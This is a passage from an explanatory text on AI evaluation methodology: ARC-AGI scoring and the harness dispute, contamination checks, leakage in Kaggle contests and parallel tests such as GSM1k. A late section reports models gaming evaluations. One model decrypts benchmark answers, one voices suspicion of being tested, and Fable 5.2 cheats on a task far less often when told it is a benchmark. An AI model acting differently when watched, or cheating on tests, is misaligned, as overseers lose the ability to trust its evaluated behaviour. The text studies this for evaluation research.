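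The number of independent tasks limits how precise the average score can be, just as the number of cameras or hospitals does. Setlur and colleagues took two trained models whose accuracies differed by 0.5 points over 120 held-out classes, then compared them 100 times on random sets of 20 classes, the number that miniImageNet uses for testing. The worse model scored higher in 15% of the comparisons. In another 25%, the better model's lead was more than twice its true size.

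Each comparison used 20,000 tasks, but 20 classes yield only 15,504 different groups of five, all drawn from the same few classes, so more tasks of this kind would not have helped. Using more classes did help. For two models trained on a larger benchmark with the same true difference, 9% of comparisons ranked the models in the wrong order with 20 test classes, and none did with 160.

FLAN's 25 datasets belong to far fewer types of task, and the hardest split in StrategyBench has only seven categories. Even if those seven were a random sample of all categories, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of 51 percentage points for average accuracy. Evaluators should therefore publish the score for every held-out task and explain how the tasks were grouped, so that readers who would group them differently can recompute the average.

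## Testing on newly invented tasks: the ARC-AGI benchmarks

Nobody outside a leading laboratory can list all the tasks its models trained on, so an evaluator who wants an unseen task may have to invent one. The best-known effort to do this is the ARC-AGI series, which began in 2019 and consists of three collections of puzzles and games meant to be easy for people and unlike anything in a model's training data. AI systems have since come close to perfect scores on all three. According to the designers, the first two versions lost much of their novelty even though the test puzzles stayed secret. The third led to a dispute about how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the software around it.

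### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed the series in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to measuring AI by its skill at particular tasks, such as board games. Developers can achieve almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is little evidence of how a system will handle something new. Chollet instead defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", in the words of ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmarks. This definition takes into account what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how far the tasks differ from that practice.

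Yogatama and colleagues' code length also rewards a model for learning from fewer examples, but it doesn't account for what the model knew at the start. Prior knowledge is hard to measure, so Chollet tried to make it irrelevant. His puzzles contain no words and require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist.

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible cell colours. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple example from *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), the input is a 3 × 3 grid with one grey cell in each row. In the output, each row is a single colour, which depends on whether its grey cell was on the left, in the middle or on the right. The solver learns from the examples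 which colour goes with which position. The next puzzle has a different rule, so remembering this one doesn't help.

A few examples never determine a rule completely. Someone wrote a program to generate more examples of this puzzle and extended the rule to wider grids, with each row divided into three regions. The extended rule also fits the original examples, but a solver would have little reason to guess it. Anyone who invents tasks like these should therefore check that people arrive at the intended answer.

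The puzzles stayed hard for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, then improved quickly. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. People take about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the first version.

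### How the first two versions lost their novelty

Official scores on both versions come from private puzzles, so a model should not have been able to memorise the answers. However, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the third version, explains that the private puzzles were too similar to the public ones. Little in the private set would be new to a model trained on enough puzzles of this type. The private puzzles were new tasks from a familiar distribution, much like the new writers in Setlur and colleagues' handwriting test.

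A developer can have a model invent training puzzles in the ARC format and solve them. The developer then checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats the process. The designers write that this can produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover the format so densely that the model has little left to work out during the test. The team that won the 2025 competition openly combined generated puzzles with test-time training and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters.

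The designers believe that commercial models benefited from similar training. Their evidence comes from an official test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of integers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" in its reasoning. In ARC's colour code, 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

Because the code is arbitrary, this is strong evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but weaker evidence that the exposure raised its score. The public puzzles had been on the web for six years, and a model could have learned the colour code from them without training on generated lookalikes. ARC Prize (2025) wrote that this kind of overfitting was happening "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell", and that it did not know how much the overfitting helped. Beger and colleagues also cite reports that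 OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Developers are free to train on a public training set, but the format is then no longer new to the model.

The designers concluded that private test tasks must come from a different distribution than any public examples.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The controls are some or all of five keys, an undo key and clicking on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or how to win and has to work them out by trying things. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter, and they contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

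The foundation divided 135 games into three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Showing people what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing commercial models over the internet, with a small risk of leaks |
| Fully private | 55 | Scoring the yearly competition |

ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 designed the private games to share few mechanics with the public ones. ARC Prize reports that one of the winners of an interim prize said in June that checks on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results, as one would expect if the two sets differ. But the designers also made the private games harder, so a lower score on them could reflect the new mechanics, the difficulty or both.

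The designers also wanted each game to be new compared with the others. As a practical check, they asked whether one program could solve two games at half the combined length of two separate solutions, or less. If $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the separate programs and $\ell_{AB}$ is the length of the joint one, the games are too similar when

$$\ell_{AB} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(\ell_A + \ell_B)$$

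This check is lenient. Suppose the shortest program that solves each game has 500 lines, and the two programs have 400 lines in common. A joint program needs those 400 lines plus 100 for each game, or 600 in all. That is only 40% shorter than the 1,000 lines of the separate programs, so the games pass as distinct. They would fail only if a 500-line program solved both, and no joint program can be shorter than that, because it would also solve each game alone. The check can catch near copies, but the claim that the games differ in more interesting ways relies mainly on the designers' judgment.

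To check that people could solve the games, the foundation recruited 486 members of the public, who tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the designers considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they encountered it. Half the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. The designers also ran programs that pressed keys at random, and aimed for levels that such a program would solve at most once in 10,000 tries, though they allowed exceptions for the easy first levels.

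### Scoring by the number of actions

The score measures how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game, including the ones spent finding out how it works. For each level, let $a$ be the number of actions the AI took and $h$ the human baseline, which is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. The level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

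The cap prevents one lucky trick from dominating the average. (The report's own formula has the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.) On a level with a human baseline of 10 actions, the scores work out as follows:

| Actions by the AI | Level score |
|---|---|
| 8 | 115%, capped from 156% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

Because of the squaring, an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline to complete a level gets a quarter of the credit.

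The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. Suppose an AI completes three of five levels, with scores of 100%, 25% and 25%. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.25}{1+2+3+4+5} = 15\%$$

A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/15 or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

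To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as a human. This has little effect on the score for that level, which would have been less than 4%, but it also prevents the model from reaching later levels, which carry more weight. The designers nevertheless consider the effect on scores negligible.

The score counts only actions that affect the game. A model may reason for any length of time between moves, and the foundation reports the cost of each run separately. The score also doesn't account for what the model learned before the test, so it measures only part of what Chollet defined, which was efficiency relative to both experience and prior knowledge.

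### From below 1% to 100% in nine months

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models on the semi-private games, with 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, reports that two newer models did no better. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had made the first clear improvement, reaching 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

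GPT-6 Astra followed in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, because the foundation tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it controls what input the model receives, what information it retains and what it can use. The foundation released its latest results on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports further gains.

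| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The foundation also announced the winners of its yearly competition, in which systems run offline on limited hardware. A system by Yi-Chia Chen solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%. A $700,000 prize went unclaimed because the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* require 100%.

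Competition scores are not comparable with those in the table, because the entrants built their systems for this benchmark. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent tests a guess about a game's rules with a short series of actions. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files it can consult after its working memory fills up. It doesn't train on the test games, but someone who knew the benchmark designed this routine. Frieder attributes the result to many such design and training choices, none of which was enough alone.

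### The dispute over the harness

In March, the foundation decided to test every model with the same minimal harness and without tools. It feared that developers would otherwise build knowledge of the games into their harnesses. To show how easy this is, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The foundation's official leaderboard therefore never includes scores on the public games.

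The designers also hired researchers to build more general harnesses around three public games, then tried these on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The designers concluded that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. However, the Duke team had not worked with either game, so in this example success did carry over to one of the two unseen games.

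In July, OpenAI raised a different objection to the standard harness, that it let a model remember too little. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with one setting changed to keep the reasoning and another, called compaction, to summarise old history instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

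The comparison was fair in that the model and the games stayed the same. The settings also contain no strategies for these games. OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, so they reflect how people normally use the model. But OpenAI trains its models to work with these settings, and another company's model might need different ones. If each company chooses its own harness, the test compares whole products rather than models.

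The foundation replied in September that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard harness compares models when they all have the same simple interface and must decide for themselves what to write down. The foundation thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games that way. The other harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. The foundation now reports results from both.

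For GPT-6 Astra, the choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Oddly, with the standard harness, the model did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. If so, the result supports OpenAI's complaint that the harness discarded something the model needed.

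Both the model and the harness made a large difference to Astra's 99.9% score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, had compared this score with Sol's 7.8%, although the two came from different harnesses. But its headline overstates the harness's role. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With OpenAI's settings, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra got nearly everything right on the harder semi-private ones.

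The choice of harness can also change which model looks best. In the December results, Claude Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points on the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra gets a perfect score with its own. As with any shifted test set, an evaluator can decide which to use by first writing down the claim to be tested. A company choosing an assistant should test each one with the memory features it will have in use, while a researcher comparing how models manage their own notes needs the shared interface.

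Neither argument justifies taking every harness result at face value. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They reached 99% by running Claude Opus 4.8 on all 25 games, rerunning those that scored below 80 with the newer Fable 5, and keeping the higher score for each game. Keeping the better of two attempts inflates the score, just as picking the best of 20 equally good models does. The researchers also had access to these games throughout.

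### What a near-perfect score shows

A score of 99.9% on 55 games leaves almost no room for failure, since failing one game completely would cost 1.8 points. If the semi-private games were a random sample of the games this studio could make, and GPT-6 Astra failed none of the 55, its failure rate on further games would be below about 5%, with 95% confidence:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/55} = 5.3\%$$

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it learned to win. The foundation now says Astra has passed human level by this measure.

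The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored only 48%. People are still cheaper, though. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

The foundation calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games, unlike the real world, have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. This position is consistent with what it wrote at the launch, but somewhat hard to reconcile with its short definition of AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. The longer definition requires that efficiency for any skill a human can acquire, which 55 grid games cannot establish.

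Critics had raised this problem before Astra appeared. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition of intelligence based on one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. Raji and colleagues' objection to general benchmarks also applies, because the confidence interval above holds only for other games from the same studio.

The scores also don't show how new the games were to Astra. The public games had been available for more than five months, and a developer could have used them to generate similar games for training, as with the earlier puzzles. This would help less with the private games, which have different mechanics, but a large enough collection of generated games might cover many of those mechanics too. In 2025 the foundation claimed that the reasoning of AI models depends on how well their knowledge covers a subject. Astra's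 success on games designed to require no specialised knowledge is strong evidence against this claim if Astra had no such training, but the claim could still be true if it did.

Beger and colleagues question whether a right answer on an ARC puzzle shows that a model has learned the rule. Using the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, they tested whether a model could use each rule in five other ways: writing a program for it, telling correct examples from incorrect ones, creating a new example, repairing a broken one, and working backwards from an output to a possible input. For the puzzle with the grey cells, working backwards means looking at three coloured rows and placing the grey cell in each.

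The five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave the right output grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%. Some of that drop comes from requiring five passes, because a model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 59% chance of passing them all. Most models also ran with little reasoning to save money. More tellingly, models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program.

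On 50 new puzzles that Beger and colleagues made by hand, the models passed all five tests in only 1% to 8% of cases. Novelty may not fully explain these low scores, since the researchers judged the new puzzles to be harder than those in ARC-AGI-1. They also checked only that at least one colleague could produce the right output, so there is no human score on the five tests for comparison. These models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so Astra might do much better. The same method would work for the games, where an evaluator could ask a model that has just won to predict the result of a new move or to design another level.

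New versions have not stayed difficult for long. ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for about five years before reasoning models made rapid progress on it, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% in under six months. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and that its tasks will require inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones.

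## Checking that a test is new to the model

Anyone can confirm that the 48 test cameras in WILDS are new to a classifier trained on it, because Koh and colleagues published the split. No such record exists for most leading language models, which learn from much of the public web and from other, mostly undisclosed data. Even someone with all the training data would have to decide how closely a training example may resemble a test example before the test no longer counts as new. The web has no clear boundary, since it contains drawings as well as photographs, exam papers as well as textbooks, and copies of many of the tests.

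### Generalisation to unfamiliar problems

In traditional machine learning, a model generalises if it does well on new examples from its training distribution. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue for a stricter standard for generative AI, including language models. They call it *novelty-based generalisation*, which means doing well on problems and tasks that did not appear in the system's training or development. Every test example must be at least a small distance from every training example. A random split usually breaks this rule because it puts similar examples in both the training and test sets.

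For a novelty-based test, the evaluator has to show that the training data contained nothing too similar to the test, whereas an i.i.d. test only requires showing that the split was random. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tested knew the contents of standard Kaggle test datasets in detail. When a model passes a professional exam, an evaluator cannot tell from the score alone whether it has the expertise or has seen similar exams.

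Their definition doesn't specify how similar a question can be to what the model has seen and still count as new. If only copies are excluded, almost any freshly written question is new, but if everything of the same type is excluded, no arithmetic problem is new to a model that has seen a few. An evaluator who calls a test new should therefore say what kind of similarity it avoids.

### Two leaks from Kaggle

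Leakage is any flaw in a test that lets a model use information it should not have. Contamination is one form. Sculley and colleagues, most of whom work at Kaggle, describe other forms from more than a decade of competitions, in which entrants look hard for any advantage.

In a 2021 competition with the SETI project Breakthrough Listen, entrants had to detect artificial "alien" signals that the organisers had added to real radio telescope recordings. The organisers adjusted the data so that recordings with and without a signal had the same average and standard deviation. But their software generated the signals as 16-bit numbers, while the background used 32-bit numbers. A 16-bit number keeps about three significant digits and a 32-bit number about seven, so tiny differences in the average and standard deviation remained. A model could separate the two classes using those differences alone,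 without detecting a signal. A held-out split would have the same flaw, and a search for copied examples would not reveal it.

Information about the test data in the 2019 LANL Earthquake Prediction challenge leaked through a research paper, which had described the data with summary statistics and a graph. A few teams found the paper and used it. Such statistics can improve a team's score even when the individual test examples stay secret. Suppose a model predicts an average of 5 seconds until the next laboratory earthquake, and the team learns that the true average in the test is 6. Adding a second to every prediction reduces the average squared error by one, although the model has learned nothing more about earthquakes.

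### Searching the training data

People with access to the training data can check it for test questions, usually by searching for long runs of words that also occur in the test. This finds copies but misses rewordings. For example, one problem in GSM8k, a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021, is to find how many pages a man writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The answer, 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624, would be the same if the problem were about a woman who sends a three-page report to each of two offices twice a week. A search for shared words would probably miss this version, as it would a translation.

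A similarity search can catch more of these. A neural network turns each text or picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items get similar lists. The evaluator then finds the training items closest to each test item. The evaluator has to decide how close is too close, and the search may miss similarities that the network represents poorly.

### Near-copies and familiar styles in CLIP's training data

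Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, applied such a search to LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images used to train versions of CLIP. Their main test was ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the objects in ImageNet. They found that LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had no close match in its training data and up to 69% of those with duplicates.

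That correlation doesn't prove that the matches helped, because common objects may be both easier to recognise and more often drawn. The researchers therefore retrained CLIP without the matches. For each sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, then deleted every web image that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of CLIP's roughly 201 million training images.

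Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Models trained only on ImageNet that match CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to get about 14%. Removing the close matches therefore reduced CLIP's 36-point advantage by only about 5 points.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a later study with the same lead researcher, challenged this conclusion. After a similar pruning for six test sets at once, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were still drawings, paintings or other renditions. This pruning had removed pictures that resembled particular test images but left millions of others in the same style. The study compared CLIP models trained on 57 million images each, using test sets that the researchers had cleared of pictures in the wrong style.

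| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The two results are compatible because the studies differed in how broadly they excluded training images similar to the test images. CLIP needed to have seen drawings, but not a near-copy of the particular sketch being tested. The 2023 result is more relevant to someone with new drawings of familiar kinds, and the 2024 result to someone whose images are unlike anything on the web.

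### Distortions that are rare on the web

The corrupted images in ImageNet-C are also no longer new to web-trained models, because the web has many noisy and blurred pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with unrelated image patches, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. The benchmark applies each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories.

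Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is newer than ImageNet-C to a web-trained model:

1. They easily found web images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions by searching for the names of the corruptions and related terms.
2. Models did much worse on LAION-C.
3. A standard measure of the distance between two image collections, computed from a CLIP network's features, was about 70 between LAION-C and the web images and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

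The second point is weak because a test can be harder without being less familiar. The third depends on CLIP's features, which may represent strange pictures poorly.

The researchers ran a further experiment to check that the task was possible, and it provides better evidence. They fine-tuned a large web-trained model on about 336,000 other ImageNet pictures with the same distortions. Its average accuracy over the six distortions rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures hardly changed. As in a matched comparison, only the training changed, so about 30 points of the original drop in accuracy came from a lack of training on these distortions.

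Even so, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 people, who saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds, on most of the distortions. People were better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. The models' scores suggest that progress on shifted images does not come only from having seen the same corruption before. But Li and colleagues chose and adjusted the distortions partly by trying them on models, and few users will ever have a photograph broken into bent lines, so the scores do not estimate how well a model handles a typical unfamiliar image.

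### Comparing older and newer questions

Someone without access to a model's training data can compare the model's accuracy on questions published before and after that data ends. If the model does much worse on the later questions, it may have learned the earlier ones in training, but the later ones may also be harder. Testing a second model, whose training data covers both periods, helps distinguish between these explanations.

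Suppose model A falls from 80% on the older questions to 70% on the newer ones, while model B, which could have seen both sets, falls from 82% to 78%. The newer questions then seem to be about 4 points harder, so the other 6 points of A's drop may come from contamination. This estimate assumes that harder questions affect both models equally and that B had seen both sets about equally often. It also requires reliable cutoff dates, but developers may add newer data in later stages of training.

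Some benchmarks regularly add new questions to make such comparisons possible. LiveBench draws questions from sources such as recent news and research papers, and keeps the newest ones private for a time. MathArena, which Balunović and colleagues described in 2025, tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place. Its results showed strong signs of contamination in scores on the 2024 AIME, a well-known contest, but the best models also did well on harder contests from 2025. Contamination evidently inflated some scores but did not account for all of the models' ability.

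SWE-bench-Live, which Microsoft researchers released in 2025, collects recent programming problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. The best system tested solved about 19% of them, compared with about 43% of the problems in an older fixed benchmark. Contamination may explain part of this gap, but the new problems also come from many more software projects, so the comparison can't show how much.

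### GSM1k, a parallel test

Writing a new test to the same specification as the old one gives more control over difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k. They called the new test GSM1k and built it without any help from language models:

1. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed a specified number of steps. The mix of steps matched the estimated mix in GSM8k.
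2. Reviewers checked the 2,108 resulting problems, and other people solved them without seeing the intended answers. The team dropped every problem on which the answers differed, leaving 1,419.
3. A final audit left 1,375. The team kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

The researchers then checked whether the two tests were alike. They showed people four GSM8k problems and one new one, and people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. That comparison is too small to rule out a modest difference in difficulty, but it gives no sign that the new problems were harder.

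Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. The margin of error for the difference is about 3 points for tests of this size and accuracy near 80%, so the largest drops are not just noise. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

Phi-2 lost 6 points on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, so a drop did not mean that a model could only recite answers. A model whose score does not drop may still have seen the test in training. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company would have cleaned the data only for that model. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test.

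They also tried to detect memorised questions from the probability that a model gives to their text. For a problem with $c$ characters, made up of the tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, they computed

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

A high value means that the wording is predictable to the model, perhaps because it was in the training data. Models with higher averages tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had an unusually large drop but a fairly low average. The researchers suspect that its training, which rewarded correct solution steps, passed on information about GSM8k solutions without including the problems themselves. The Llemma models had high averages and almost no drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data.

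Data contamination is therefore probably not the only cause of the drops. A developer can also collect training problems similar to GSM8k or choose the version of a model that scores best on it. A parallel test can expose some of this, but GSM1k was designed to closely resemble GSM8k, so a model trained on millions of similar problems would do well on both, as probably happened with the private ARC-AGI puzzles.

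By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95% on GSM8k, so neither test is now very informative about leading models. The method is still useful for other benchmarks.

### Repeatable tests and new ones

Anyone can rerun a public test, correct its labels and judge whether its questions suit the task. But developers can also train on it, on purpose or by accident. A private test reduces that risk, but outsiders can't inspect the questions and have to trust the test's owner.

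As a rule of thumb, Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked as soon as someone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. Many providers let customers turn off the storage of their prompts, but an evaluator still has to trust the provider to keep this policy and everyone who handles the data to follow it. Under the rule, every published benchmark counts as leaked, and so does any private one that has been used on a commercial model. GSM1k fails the rule because Zhang and colleagues had to send its problems to several companies. They kept a few extra problems out of the test in case the rest leaked.

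A company might not train on the questions it receives, so the rule will reject some tests that are still new. But an evaluator can apply the rule without knowing what happens inside the company.

A test can keep some of the benefits of both publishing its questions and withholding them. FACTS Grounding, a test of whether answers stick to a given document, has a public half and a private half. A model that does much better on the public half may have trained on it. LiveBench can publish its older questions because it keeps adding new ones. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%, so that others could eventually check their work.

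Sculley and colleagues would rather repeat the procedure than the test, and they recommend competitions for this. Everyone submits a system by a deadline, and the organisers test all the systems on the same new data, if necessary on computers with no network connection. The strongest designs use answers or questions that do not exist yet when the teams submit:

- In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do before laboratories had found out. The organisers scored the predictions months later, from newly published results.
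- The Konwinski Prize froze the submitted programming systems for three months, then tested them on software problems that people had reported on GitHub in the meantime.

Sculley and colleagues answer four opposing views. The first is that a steady flow of new public benchmarks is enough. They reply that publishing a benchmark spoils it. The second is that deadlines exclude good late entries, but Kaggle's staff have found that combining entries hardly improves on the best one, which suggests that little was left to gain. The third favours LM Arena, where members of the public ask questions and vote on models' answers. Sculley and colleagues value the fresh questions but doubt that an anonymous crowd can supply enough expert problems. The fourth is that only performance in real use matters. They accept this for highly specialised uses but argue that the field also needs controlled tests to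 learn why models succeed or fail.

Their employer runs competitions, which probably makes them more enthusiastic about the idea. Their reply about deadlines is also weak, because combining existing entries doesn't show how well methods invented later would perform. A company that refuses to hand over its model cannot enter an offline competition, which excludes many of the models people most want to test. But an evaluator can use the best part of the idea without a competition, by fixing the version of a model, writing down the scoring rule and waiting for new data.

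### When a model recognises the test

A model with access to the web can find a test's answers while taking it. BrowseComp questions require information that is hard to find online, but some of the answers have leaked onto public pages. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) also reports cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. In one set of results, the model had solved 11 questions in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right. The correction lowered its score only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

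It is a bigger problem if a model recognises a test of behaviour, such as Anthropic's blackmail dilemmas, because these tests are meant to predict what the model will do in real use. Evaluators keep such tests new by inventing situations unlike the training data, but unusual situations can look staged. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Anthropic's November release of a model that voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

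Anthropic also had an automated judge look for signs of such awareness inside the model. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the judge concluded that awareness of a test had affected a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

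A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and the added line may have worked partly as a hint about how to behave.

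Evaluators can run the same comparison on their own tests. If the added line changes the result, the score without the line is also in doubt, because the model may have recognised the test in some of those runs too. Suppose Fable 5.2 recognised the test in 40% of the runs without the line and cheated in 7% of those. Its overall cheating rate of 34% would then mean that it cheated in 52% of the runs where it did not recognise the test, and that 52% would be the best guide to its behaviour in real use.

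## Why papers still report held-out splits, and what would change that

Many of the tests described so far are free to download, but most papers don't use anything similar. For *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) read 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language, vision and medical imaging, and found that 195 of them evaluated a model.

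| What the paper reported | Language (97 papers) | Vision and medical imaging (98) | All (195) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on i.i.d. test data | 78 | 97 | 175 (90%) |
| Results on data from another distribution | 28 | 25 | 53 (27%) |
| Error bars | 10 | 16 | 26 (13%) |
| Significance tests | 24 | 7 | 31 (16%) |

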